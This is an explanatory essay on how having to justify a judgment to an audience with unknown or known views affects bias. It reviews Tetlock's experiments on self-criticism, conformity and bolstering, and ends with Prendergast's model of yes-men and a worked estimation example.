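# Accountability to audiences with unknown views as a check on biased judgment

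## What it means to answer for a judgment

In the psychology of judgment, accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's judgment to someone else. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s, partly because people tend to judge themselves and their friends too kindly, and having to give reasons might make them fairer. In some experiments it did. In others, people who had to give reasons held more firmly to their original judgment or agreed with whoever was going to ask for them.

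Suppose a manager has to rate two employees, one of whom is a friend. Before she fills in the forms, she learns that a reviewer she has never met will ask her how she arrived at the ratings. She does not know what he thinks of either employee, or whether he prefers strict managers to generous ones. The reviewer is her audience, which in this research means the person or body to whom someone must justify a judgment. Because she has not yet recorded her ratings, she can still change her mind about her friend.

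In *An accountability account*, a review of research on organisations, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) treat accountability as a state of mind. The manager must believe that a review meeting could take place and that she might have to explain herself there, even if the meeting never happens. If no manager takes a company's written review procedure seriously, managers will rate their staff much as if the procedure did not exist.

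### Being watched, paid or punished

A camera over the manager's desk would make her feel observed, but she would not have to give reasons for her judgments. Observation and accountability are hard to separate in experiments. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) told their accountable participants that they would have to justify their opinions in a taped conversation, and a tape recorder is a standard way of making people self-conscious. The researchers argue that self-consciousness alone could not explain their results, because the taping was the same for every accountable group, while the groups' thinking differed with what they knew about the audience and whether they had already taken a position.

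In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked students to grade their own essays. They traced the effect of accountability to identifiability, meaning that the audience could connect the grades with a particular person. Identifiable students expected someone to evaluate them and paid more attention to their weaknesses. When people rate themselves, being identifiable to an evaluator may account for much of accountability's effect, even before anyone asks them for reasons.

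Having to justify an opinion differs from having to state it. Tetlock and colleagues cite experiments on overattribution, the tendency to infer a person's real views from behaviour that the situation forced on them. People overattributed more when they expected to pass on their impressions to a listener who knew nothing about the matter, and less when they expected to justify them. Tetlock and colleagues also cite research in which raising the importance of a task increased overconfidence while accountability reduced it, so accountability does not work simply by making the task matter more.

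Paying people for accuracy gives them a motive to be right without requiring them to convince anyone. If someone could measure accuracy, the manager could earn a bonus for accurate ratings without explaining how she reached them. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance appraisal, separated reward from justification in a similar setting. Some raters expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward.

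Punishment is harder to separate from accountability because many researchers include it in the definition. Hall and colleagues consider people accountable only if the evaluation could lead to rewards or sanctions. That is stricter than the definition at the start of this section, and the essay experiments suggest it is too strict. The audience in those experiments had no power over the students, but the students still graded themselves lower when they expected to defend the grades. The prospect of looking conceited or foolish was apparently enough to lower them. In a workplace, accountability and the possibility of punishment usually occur together, since the reviewer who hears a manager's poor explanation may also have a say in that manager's promotion.

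### What varies from one setting to another

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) ask managers of intelligence agencies who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Each part of this question can change how a person thinks, so the word "accountability" alone describes very little.

The audience may be a superior or a peer, friendly or adversarial, tolerant of dissent or not. It also matters whether the person respects the audience. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), an interview with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the journalist Julie Beck quotes research on how people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their own views more vigorously or stop engaging with the task. If the manager thinks that head office should not be involved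 with her team, the review could make her more stubborn about her friend.

What she knows about the reviewer's views matters at least as much. If a colleague had told her that this reviewer always cuts high ratings, she could lower the friend's score without thinking about the friend's work.

She learns of the review before she takes a position, so her accountability is pre-decisional. If the invitation had come after she submitted the ratings, her accountability would be post-decisional, because she would already have taken a position.

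Finally, the reviewer may judge how she reached the ratings or how they turned out. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) defines process accountability as having to justify one's efforts and strategies, and outcome accountability as having to answer for results, however one achieved them. Pure outcome accountability is close to payment by results, because the explanation no longer counts. Most laboratory studies of bias use a loose kind of process accountability, in which participants know that someone will examine their reasons but know as little as possible about what that person would like to hear.

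### Tetlock's social contingency model

Most of this research starts from Tetlock's social contingency model, which he set out in a 1985 book chapter and named for the idea that how people think depends on their social situation. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, he compared the decision maker to a politician and assumed that everyone, everywhere, has to account for their conduct, and that people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. He added an idea from cognitive psychology, that people save mental effort where they can. Three responses follow from this combination.

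When a person knows the audience's views and has no earlier position to protect, the easiest way to win approval is to adopt those views. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It leads to conformity, in which the person's stated or actual view shifts towards the audience's.

A person who does not know the audience's views cannot simply adopt them. The manager cannot tell whether her reviewer will object to a high rating for the friend or a low one for the other employee, so she has to prepare for both objections. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, which means looking for objections to one's own view before others can raise them. The model does not require her to care about fairness. She wants to avoid embarrassment, and with this reviewer that means finding the weak points in her own case.

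Once she has handed in the ratings, both of these responses have greater drawbacks. Giving way now would make her look unprincipled or incompetent, so she puts her effort into defensive bolstering, collecting reasons for the position she has already committed to.

Tetlock and colleagues allowed that people may use more than one response at a time. Someone who faces an unknown audience may guess at its likely position, shift towards the guess and still think through the objections. They also raised the possibility that a person who does not know what the audience thinks could pick the middle of the scale, which keeps any disagreement small and takes no thought. The manager could give both employees a three out of five and prepare two bland sentences. Her ratings would look even-handed although she had not considered either employee's work.

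Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to tell which response a person is making. Tetlock told Beck that a politician who moves towards the public's position can look like a coward or like someone serving the popular will. Bolstering can look rigid or principled, and self-criticism can look thoughtful or like flip-flopping. A person's final position is therefore poor evidence of how they reached it, so researchers needed a way to examine the reasoning itself.

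### Measuring how people think

The usual measure is integrative complexity, which Schroder, Driver and Streufert developed in the 1960s to study how individuals differ in thinking style. Coders score a text from 1 to 7, looking first for differentiation, the number of distinct considerations about an issue, and then for integration, the links the writer draws between them. Integration requires differentiation, since a single consideration has nothing to connect to.

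Tetlock and colleagues give examples from participants who wrote about capital punishment. One participant, whose answer scored 1, wrote that executions are barbaric however evil the crime, and that it is hard to see why some people fail to understand this. Another, whose answer scored 3, was torn because some crimes seemed to demand death, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. This participant gave both considerations without resolving the conflict between them. A third, whose answer scored 5, explained the disagreement by the different standpoints of victims and criminals, and drew from this a rule that favoured execution only where guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is especially vicious. Even scores mark the transitions between these levels. A score of 7 requires a grasp of complex trade-offs between values, and no participant reached it.

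The score measures how reasoning is structured, so an opponent of the death penalty can earn a 5 as easily as a supporter. The manager could weigh her friend's reliability against his poor results, connect the two sensibly, and still give him the wrong rating, because the score doesn't measure accuracy. Average scores in the 1989 experiment were low, between 1.3 and 2.1 for every group. In this literature, "more complex thinking" often means that more people mentioned a second consideration, and rarely that many of them reached a worked-out synthesis.

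The same experiment used a simpler measure alongside it, the balance index. Judges sorted each thought that a participant had listed as liberal, conservative or neutral. With L, C and N for the number of each kind, the index is

balance index = max(L, C) / (L + C + N)

or the share of all listed thoughts that fall on the dominant side. A participant who lists five thoughts against the death penalty scores 1. One who lists three against, one in favour and one neutral scores 0.6. Despite its name, then, a high value means a one-sided list. Three thoughts against and two neutral ones also give 0.6, although that participant has considered no opposing argument, so a low value is weaker evidence of self-criticism than it seems. In practice the two measures moved closely together, with an average correlation of −0.80.

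The sample's politics affect both to some degree. Participants in the 1989 study listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often served to qualify a liberal argument. As a result, the number of conservative thoughts rose with complexity (correlation 0.34), while the number of liberal thoughts hardly did (0.07). In a group that leans heavily one way, a text scores as complex partly because it mentions the minority's view.

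### Why self-serving and partial judgments are a natural target

Expecting a conversation will not correct errors that come from missing information, but the manager's likely error is in which facts she looks for and when she stops looking. She can favour her friend using only true facts, such as that he stayed late in March and the other employee missed a deadline. An audience that might raise the facts she omitted gives her a reason to look for them first. Bias works similarly in moral judgments that touch a person's own interests, since most actions offer something to excuse and something to blame.

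Sedikides and colleagues describe several such selective habits in self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself above others on qualities one cares about. People privately define traits in ways that favour themselves, remember praise of their strengths better than criticism of their weaknesses, and take credit for success but not blame for failure. Sedikides and colleagues also considered that accountability might increase self-enhancement. People often assume that others share their good opinion of themselves, and they may present themselves more favourably when threatened. Someone practised at finding convenient reasons in private can use the same skill to defend a judgment in public.

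In their first experiment, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded their own work. Those who expected to defend their grades to an accomplished doctoral student graded themselves about half a point lower on a nine-point scale. The lower grades were not necessarily more accurate, and the experimenters said they could not tell whether the students had really changed their minds or wanted to appear modest. The manager's case also differs because a friend's interests are at stake, and people who are modest about themselves may not be strict about a friend.

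### Origins of the research

Hall and colleagues trace the field to studies of negotiation in the 1970s. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, which gave little reason to expect accountability to improve judgment. Two papers Tetlock published in 1983 offered more reason to. In one, people who expected a liberal or conservative audience shifted their stated views towards that audience's, while people who knew nothing of the audience's views kept their positions and thought about them in more complex ways. In the other, accountability made people less attached to their first impressions. Tetlock's 1985 chapter argued that laboratory psychology had studied judgment as though nobody ever had to answer for it, and proposed the politician as a model of the decision maker to complement the solitary information processor. The 1989 experiment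 then tested all three responses together.

By the end of the 1990s there were enough conflicting results for a full review. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or amplifies it, and most later work takes its questions from theirs. The field was still small in 1998, when Frink and Klimoski found fewer than 50 references to accountability in the management and psychology journals, about half from five researchers and their colleagues. It has grown a good deal since, and the systematic review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016.

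Tetlock has become cautious about how much accountability can help in practice. He told Beck that most forms of it do not improve judgment. In his account, accountability helps only when people expect, before they commit themselves, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know.

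## How an audience with unknown views changes thinking

Suppose a student learns that in a few minutes she will have to explain her opinion of the death penalty to a stranger. She doesn't know the stranger's views, so she can't simply adopt them and must prepare for more than one kind of critic. She imagines what a supporter of the death penalty would say to her, then what an opponent would say, and checks whether she has an answer. She can rebut some objections, but she has to qualify her opinion to meet others, and a few may change it. If she began by thinking that murderers deserve to die, she might end up favouring execution only where guilt is certain. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this preemptive self-criticism with a sentence such a student might write: "I may favor capital punishment, but I understand the opposing arguments."

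Someone preparing to answer to an unknown audience may stop searching once she has a reply that sounds adequate, and she cannot anticipate an objection she has never come across. Such an audience can lead her to consider more things, but she may still weigh them badly. In the dilution experiment, accountability led people to give more weight to irrelevant facts.

She might also try to avoid the conversation. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green and colleagues (2000) studied low-effort ways of evading a decision (passing it to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation) alongside the high-effort search for a complex compromise. The experiments below mostly prevented such evasion, because participants had to write down their thoughts and mark their answers before the session ended. Outside the laboratory, some people will avoid answering, for example by forwarding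 a difficult question to a colleague, so laboratory results may overstate how often an unknown audience makes people think harder.

Some organisations could deliberately create an audience whose views are unknown. According to Psych Safety, Tetlock recommended in his 1985 chapter that researchers study Alexander George's proposal for multiple advocacy, a structured debate in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for different policies before their leaders. George thought it crucial that nobody knew what the leaders preferred. If the advocates knew, they could argue for the leaders' favourite policy, and the debate would only appear balanced.

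### The 1989 experiment

The 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger varied what people knew about their audience and whether they had already taken a position. The researchers randomly assigned 325 participants to eight groups and asked everyone about four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

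The experimenter promised all participants that their written thoughts would be confidential and untraceable. The unaccountable participants were told that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers, and were asked to be completely candid. The accountable participants were also told that they would explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. One accountable group learned nothing more about this person. Another learned that the partner held consistently liberal views, supporting affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposing tuition and the death penalty. A third expected a consistently conservative partner with the opposite positions.

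Half of the groups spent five minutes listing their thoughts and then marked their attitudes on rating scales. The other half marked the scales first. Participants in both orders knew about the audience before they stated any attitude. The order determined only whether they wrote their thoughts before or after committing themselves to a position.

For each issue, participants rated the policy from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Two coders scored the thoughts for integrative complexity. One coder didn't know the hypotheses or which group had produced each text, and the researchers used that coder's score when the two disagreed. The table shows the group averages across the four issues. A high balance index means a one-sided list.

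| Audience | Order | Complexity (1 to 7) | Balance index (0 to 1) | Attitude (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Thoughts, then attitudes | 1.56 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Unknown views | Thoughts, then attitudes | 2.05 | 0.75 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | Thoughts, then attitudes | 1.66 | 0.82 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | Thoughts, then attitudes | 1.76 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
| None | Attitudes, then thoughts | 1.64 | 0.86 | 4.64 |
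| Unknown views | Attitudes, then thoughts | 1.39 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | Attitudes, then thoughts | 1.32 | 0.92 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | Attitudes, then thoughts | 1.47 | 0.90 | 4.67 |

Participants who faced an audience with unknown views and had not yet taken a position scored significantly higher on complexity than each of the other seven groups. The pattern was statistically significant on three of the four issues. On the fourth, tuition, it was in the same direction but not significant.

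Participants who knew their partner's views, and who wrote their thoughts first, shifted towards those views. Those expecting a liberal were about 0.7 points more liberal than unaccountable participants, and those expecting a conservative were about 0.4 points more conservative. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that the mostly liberal atmosphere among participants made them reluctant to move to the right.

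When participants wrote after committing to a position, by contrast, all three accountable groups scored lower on complexity than the unaccountable group, although the gap for a conservative audience was only 0.17 points. The experiment found self-criticism, conformity and bolstering under roughly the conditions Tetlock's model predicted.

### How large the gain was

Before people committed to a position, an audience with unknown views raised the complexity of their answers by 0.49 points over no audience. This is a small change on a seven-point scale. It could come from about half of the answers rising by one level, or about a quarter rising by two.

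The half-point gain looks larger relative to the differences between people. The published test statistic, with about 41 participants in each group, implies a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Half a point separated the groups clearly because scores were bunched so closely at the bottom of the scale.

Part of the 0.49-point difference may have nothing to do with what participants knew about the audience, because the unaccountable group expected no conversation, tape recorder or partner. The accountable groups all expected the same taped discussion, so comparing them with one another better isolates the effect of not knowing the audience's views. Participants who expected the unknown audience scored 0.39 points higher than those who expected the liberal audience and 0.29 points higher than those who expected the conservative one. These differences, roughly 0.7 and 0.5 standard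 deviations by the same calculation, are a fairer estimate of what uncertainty about the audience added.

Tetlock's 1983 study of policy opinions showed the same pattern. According to Psych Safety, participants in that study who shifted their views towards those of a known audience did not think in more complex ways than usual. Tetlock ran both experiments with much the same method, so the 1989 experiment confirms the main result less strongly than an independent replication would.

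Some of the accountable participants may also have tried harder because they were more anxious. On seven-point scales, accountable participants in the 1989 study rated themselves more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11) and more uncomfortable with the experiment (4.26 against 3.15). They also reported having more fun (3.93 against 3.15), which Tetlock and colleagues took as a sign that accountability had focused their attention on the task. The prospect of a conversation with a fellow participant was enough to produce these differences. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, a paper on tolerance of civilian casualties in war, gives a range of penalties for a poor justification, from scornful stares to loss of life, and these participants risked only the mildest of them.

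If nervousness about the conversation drives self-criticism, socially anxious people should be more self-critical. The researchers report this pattern in the group that faced an unknown audience before committing to a view. However, they print the correlation as −0.38, and the minus sign contradicts their description, so the finding is uncertain. Dogmatism, which they also measured, did not predict who became self-critical or defensive.

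### Expecting disagreement

The balance index complicates the explanation based on unknown views. Before committing themselves, participants who expected a conservative partner wrote lists as even-handed as those who expected a partner with unknown views, with scores of 0.74 and 0.75. Those who expected a liberal partner wrote less balanced lists, scoring 0.82, the same as participants with no audience. Since most participants leaned liberal, a conservative partner would probably disagree with them. Perhaps people consider the other side whenever they expect disagreement, and an unknown audience works partly because it might disagree.

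The counts of individual thoughts fit this explanation. Participants who were not held accountable listed an average of 1.75 liberal and 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Those who expected a conservative partner listed 1.49 liberal and 0.93 conservative thoughts, those who expected a partner with unknown views listed 1.64 and 0.89, and those who expected a liberal partner listed 2.00 and 0.49.

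But a participant can also produce an even-handed list by conforming. A liberal who borrows enough of a conservative partner's arguments will list about as many conservative thoughts as liberal ones. The attitude scores suggest that some of this happened, because participants who expected a conservative moved 0.43 points to the right, while those facing an unknown audience moved only 0.12. The same balance score may therefore reflect persuasion in one group and self-criticism in the other. Complexity distinguishes the two groups better, and participants facing an unknown audience scored significantly higher on it, by 0.29 points.

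In earlier work, including Tetlock's 1983 study, participants who resisted shifting their views towards their audience's wrote more complex thoughts than those who shifted. The 1989 experiment confirmed this only in part. Among participants expecting a liberal partner, those with more conservative positions wrote more complex and more balanced thoughts (the correlation with complexity was 0.24). But when participants expected a conservative partner, those who stayed liberal did not write more complex thoughts than the others (the correlation was −0.01).

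Tetlock and colleagues attributed the difference to the setting, since a liberal who disagreed with one conservative partner was still in the majority among participants. Alternatively, participants with conservative positions may have scored higher simply because conservative thoughts tended to raise complexity scores in this sample.

The 1989 experiment chose partners by ideology, so a conservative partner would disagree with some participants and agree with others. Its results support a benefit from unknown views, but they don't show how much of that benefit a known opponent could provide. An experimenter could separate the effect of not knowing an audience's views from that of expecting disagreement by recording participants' opinions some weeks in advance. Some participants would then expect a partner known to disagree with them, and others a partner about whom they knew nothing.

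### What changed once participants had taken a position

Committing to a position simplified people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it to someone. Tetlock's model implied that private commitment would be enough, but unaccountable participants wrote about equally complex thoughts before and after marking their attitudes (1.56 and 1.64). They did list more liberal thoughts afterwards (2.26 against 1.75), so stating a position in private seems to have brought more supporting reasons to mind.

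The change was especially clear when the audience's views were unknown. The average was 2.05 among participants who wrote their thoughts first, but 1.39 among those who marked their attitudes first, although both groups expected the same kind of partner and had learned of the conversation at the same point. Knowing in advance that a stranger would ask questions did not lead the second group to write self-critical lists. They may have marked the scales too quickly to think much about objections, or they may have thought of objections but left them out once they had a position to defend. It is unclear which happened, because the experiment did not record that group's thoughts before the ratings.

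Conformity disappeared in the same groups, which the researchers had not expected. When participants marked their attitudes first, those expecting a liberal averaged 4.71 and those expecting a conservative 4.67. If agreeing with an audience were an automatic shortcut, participants should not have needed five minutes of writing to do it. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the participants who conformed had tried to see the issues from their partner's point of view and had adopted part of it. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shift in attitudes shrank but did not vanish, so the thoughts explain some of the conformity, and a simpler wish to please may also contribute.

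People prepared for the conversation whether or not they knew their partner's views, but those who knew them focused on one political outlook. Someone preparing to talk with a conservative gives conservative arguments some real thought but has no reason to examine them critically.

### Judging other people more carefully

Policy questions about nuclear weapons or tuition have no correct answer, so the experiments on them cannot show whether accountability improved anyone's judgment. Tetlock also tested accountability on judgments about people, where psychologists had already documented specific errors.

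One of these is overattribution, also called correspondence bias. Gilbert and Malone give the example of a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights. She may believe in freedom of choice, or she may be pandering to a liberal audience. An observer who takes the speech as proof of her beliefs ignores the second possibility.

In a 1967 experiment that Cervone describes, Jones and Harris demonstrated the error with essays about Fidel Castro. Participants read a pro-Castro essay and estimated the writer's real opinion. Some knew that the writer had no choice about which side to take, but they still judged the writer to be relatively favourable to Castro.

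In 1985 Tetlock used this essay method to test accountability. People who expected to justify their impressions of the writer showed less overattribution, which Tetlock and colleagues later explained as greater sensitivity to the situational pressures on others. That explanation fits the mechanism well, because it is easy to imagine a critic asking "How do you know she believes it?", and the obvious weak point in the judgment is that somebody else chose the writer's side.

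Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, studied overconfidence. They showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, Jackson's Personality Research Form, and asked them to predict those people's answers to 16 more. The researchers could then compare the predictions with the real answers to see how many were right and whether participants were as accurate as they thought. Someone who reports being 80% sure of each prediction, for example, is appropriately confident if about 80% of the predictions are correct.

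One group believed that its responses would be anonymous. Before seeing any questionnaire answers, a second group learned that it would have to justify its responses. A third group learned this only after reading the first 16 answers. The participants who knew from the start formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and had more appropriate confidence than the other two groups.

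This experiment fills a gap left by the policy studies, because complexity and accuracy rose together, but it does not show that complexity caused the accuracy. Participants who expected questions may have read the 16 answers more attentively, which could have improved both. This may not matter much to the practical case for accountability, but it matters to the theory. Paying attention to evidence is a different activity from searching one's own view for weaknesses, and an experimenter could produce either without the other.

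### Thinking differently or speaking differently

A sceptic could explain all these results by saying that people who expect questions from a stranger think as they always do and only express themselves more carefully. On this view, they add a qualification, state lower confidence and choose a moderate answer, and the researcher mistakes these changes for more self-critical thinking.

Tetlock accepts that some responses to accountability are only for show. In an interview with Beck published in Government Executive (2017), he describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move to their audience's position and snap back when the audience disappears. He adds that people can also move without being aware of it. If people can state opinions for show, they can also express doubts for show.

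In the 1989 study, participants facing an unknown audience did not generally play safe by moving their attitudes toward the middle of the scale, though a few may have done so. Their attitudes averaged 4.68, compared with 4.80 for unaccountable participants, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. If everyone in the unknown-audience group had moved halfway to the midpoint, their average would have been about 4.40.

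The thought lists are better evidence than the ratings, because participants wrote them under a promise of confidentiality and the discussion partner would see only the ratings. But participants who had just heard about a taped conversation may have doubted that promise, or they may have used the list to draft what they were going to say. Tetlock and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out concern for appearances. They wrote that a wish to look sound and private discomfort with conflicting thoughts could both explain why accountable people bolstered their positions, and argued that the two explanations were complementary.

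This kind of caution, rather than better judgment, could also explain part of the improvement in judging other people. A participant who gives every essay writer a middling rating will seem less prone to overattribution, and one who lowers every confidence rating will seem less overconfident. But caution would not make participants more sensitive to whether the writer had a choice, because a cautious participant would give middling ratings both to writers who chose their side and to those who did not.

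Of the results in Tetlock and Kim's experiment, the improvement in accuracy is the hardest to explain as a change in wording alone. Lowering one's stated confidence can bring it closer to one's accuracy, but it does not correct a wrong prediction about somebody's questionnaire answer. Participants who learned of their accountability late, but before making their predictions, had the same reason to sound careful as those who knew from the beginning. If careful wording were the whole explanation, the two groups should have had much the same results, but they did not. Similarly, in Tetlock's murder-trial study, only people who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence benefited.

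Other researchers have found improvements that people could not easily produce just by choosing their words carefully. In their chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously and judge more accurately how things around them vary together. They also cite cases in which accountability did harm, so they do not present these findings as typical.

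On balance, some people think differently when they prepare for an audience whose views they don't know. The evidence is strongest for questions with a right answer, when participants know of the audience before they see the information. It is weaker for opinions on policy, where thinking is measured by what people write while they expect a conversation. In the 1989 experiment, no participants had to list their thoughts again once they no longer expected the conversation.

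### Which conditions have support

In a 1999 review citing 190 works, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people are most likely to think self-critically and with effort when they learn of their accountability before forming an opinion and the audience meets five conditions: its views are unknown, it is interested in accuracy, it is more interested in how people reach a judgment than in which judgment they reach, it is reasonably well informed, and it has a legitimate reason to ask.

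Each condition removes a way to avoid careful thought. If the audience does not care about accuracy, a pleasant answer is enough. If it looks only at the result, people do not need to prepare to explain their reasoning, and if it knows little about the subject, it may accept a weak argument. Legitimacy matters because people may hold more firmly to their views or disengage when they think an audience has no right to ask.

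The effect of unknown views has the strongest separate evidence, because the 1983 and 1989 experiments changed what participants knew about the audience while keeping the rest of the task the same. Tetlock and Kim and the murder-trial study also provide direct evidence that timing matters. Researchers have also compared accountability for process with accountability for outcomes, and the results depend on the task.

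There is less evidence that an audience's interest in accuracy, its knowledge and its legitimacy matter. The 1989 experiment did not vary any of them. Participants in the unknown-audience group heard only that they would talk to another participant, and the instructions gave them no reason to think that this person was an expert or cared about accuracy. They still produced the most complex thoughts, so an audience can have an effect without being described as having these qualities, although participants may have assumed some of them. The experimenter did give a reason for the questions, saying that the discussion would help researchers understand how people communicate attitudes, so the experiment did not test an audience with no legitimate reason to ask.

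Research on overattribution suggests that how much the audience knows may matter. Expecting an uninformed listener made the error worse, while expecting to justify an impression reduced it. But the uninformed listener was also waiting for a description and had not asked for reasons, so the difference may not be due to knowledge. Testing knowledge alone would require asking for a justification in both cases and varying only how much the audience knew.

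Later writers argue that the effect of accountability also depends on the kind of error. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* repeats the requirement that accountability come before the task, and adds that it helps only with biases that arise because people don't use all the relevant cues and don't pay attention to how they are deciding. Imagining critics will not correct someone who lacks the information or relies on a rule she believes is right. Tetlock and Lerner (2003) proposed a framework that uses features of the individual, the relationship and the institution to predict how accountability will affect a bias.

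Adding conditions makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, since a researcher who finds no effect can usually point to a condition the experiment did not meet. *The social context of accountability*, the thesis on performance appraisal, predicted that raters would think in more complex ways when they did not know their supervisor's view, but the results did not support the prediction. Unknown views alone were evidently not enough to produce the effect in that setting.

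*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a recent paper that also found no benefit, says that a convincing theory of how accountability reduces bias "remains elusive". It cites a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied with who held the raters accountable, whether raters had to justify their ratings or were only identifiable, whether the study was done in a laboratory or a workplace, and whether the ratings were high or low. Some of this variation fits Tetlock's explanation. For instance, a rater who must answer to the person she is rating has a good idea of what that person would like to hear.

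## How an audience with known views produces conformity

If the manager learns that her reviewer finds most ratings too generous, she can take a point off her friend's rating and expect few questions. She no longer has to prepare for a reviewer who thinks the rating is too low.

Tetlock and colleagues cite research on ingratiation in which people treated agreeing in advance as a reliable way to avoid disapproval and perhaps win approval. The manager may also have a better reason to agree. The reviewer has presumably read hundreds of ratings, and if he finds most too generous, hers may be too. She may not know which reason led her to agree.

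Knowing someone's position does not always lead to agreement. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, review research on warning people that someone will try to persuade them. They cite a 1981 paper by Cialdini and Petty, who concluded that people generally resist when they learn only that a persuasive message is coming. When people also learn the topic and the speaker's position, they may resist or move towards that position. But these people were only waiting to hear an argument, so they could disagree silently. Agreement is probably more tempting for people who have to justify a judgment, because they would have to disagree aloud.

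### Temporary and lasting shifts

The manager who lowers her friend's rating might raise it again next year under a different reviewer, which would mean that only her stated view had changed. Or she might come to believe that her friend's work is weaker than she had thought, and still believe it when nobody asks.

An experimenter can distinguish persuasion from preparation for a discussion by cancelling the discussion and asking for opinions again. In *Elastic Shifts of Opinion*, Cialdini, Levy and colleagues (1976) told students who expected to discuss an issue that the discussion had been cancelled. Opinions that had become more moderate in anticipation tended to return to their earlier positions. Much of the apparent persuasion before a conversation may therefore be people preparing for it.

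In the 1989 experiment, participants who knew their partner's politics apparently changed what they thought about as well as what they said, since their confidential lists of thoughts also leaned towards the partner's side. Nobody asked for their opinions again later, so that change may have been temporary too.

A temporary shift could become lasting if the person remembers the arguments she found for it but forgets why she looked for them. The difference between a temporary and a lasting shift may also matter less at work than in a laboratory. A manager who rates a friend and answers to the same reviewer every year always has that audience, and the friend's pay depends on the rating she submits, whatever she privately thinks of him.

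### Prendergast's theory of yes-men

Firms can create conformity by rewarding good work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies this problem in firms that use subjective performance evaluation, where rewards depend on a supervisor's opinion rather than an objective measure.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate and estimate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate is. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, she cannot reward the employee for accuracy, so she rewards him for coming close to her estimate.

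Rewarding an employee for an estimate close to his boss's is reasonable as long as he knows nothing about hers. Both estimates tend to lie near the truth, so careful work brings his closer to hers on average. But he can also try to find out what she thinks, and matching her view earns him the same reward while telling her nothing new. If she instead compares several employees with one another, each gains by finding out what the others will say.

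Conformity in this model follows from the firm's need to give employees a reason to work, and it doesn't require a vain boss or timid employees. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive contracts, because employees then have less reason to distort what they report. The desire to conform makes the firm less efficient even when workers do not mind risk. It also tends to centralise decisions, because a boss gains little by delegating to people who repeat her opinion.

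### A simpler illustration

The following model is an original illustration and does not come from Prendergast's paper. A judge has to estimate an unknown quantity θ, say the cost of a project in millions of dollars. Before investigating, the judge considers every value equally likely (a flat prior). Three other numbers matter:

s = θ + e, the judge's own reading of the cost

m = θ + u, what the evaluator believes the cost to be

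h = m + n, a hint the judge has picked up about the evaluator's belief

The errors e, u and n are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σs², σm² and σh². A larger variance means a less precise number. The judge submits a report r and receives a penalty of (r − m)². The penalty depends on the evaluator's belief, not the true cost, which the evaluator cannot observe.

The judge therefore does best by guessing m. Without a hint, the best guess is s, because the judge's best estimate of the truth is also the best estimate of what an unbiased evaluator believes. This guess misses m for two reasons, the judge's error and the evaluator's, so the variance of the miss is V = σs² + σm². A hint offers a second guess at m, with variance σh². The best report averages the two guesses and gives more weight to the more precise one:

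r = (1 − w)s + wh, where w = V / (V + σh²)

In the table, σs² = σm² = 1, so V = 2. The judge's reading is 4, and any hint points to 8.

| Hint about the evaluator's belief | σh² | w | Report | Return on a more precise reading | Variance of the evaluator's error after using the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Vague | 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Exact | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

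The return is how much the expected penalty falls for each small unit of variance that the judge removes from s. It equals (1 − w)², because an error in the reading enters the report multiplied by 1 − w, and the penalty squares the result. If the judge could halve σs², from 1 to 1/2, by spending another week on the estimate, the expected penalty would fall by 0.5 without a hint, by about 0.14 with the vague hint and by nothing with the exact one. If the judge considers a week of work as bad as a penalty of 0.3, only the judge without a hint will do it.

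The last column shows what the evaluator loses. In this example, each of the three reports on its own estimates the true cost with an error variance of 1, and so does the belief the evaluator already holds. If the report is independent, she can halve the variance by averaging it with her belief. If the judge had the vague hint, she can reduce the variance only to 3/4, even if she understands exactly how the judge uses the hint. If the judge had the exact hint, she gets her own opinion back and learns nothing, although she may take the agreement as confirmation.

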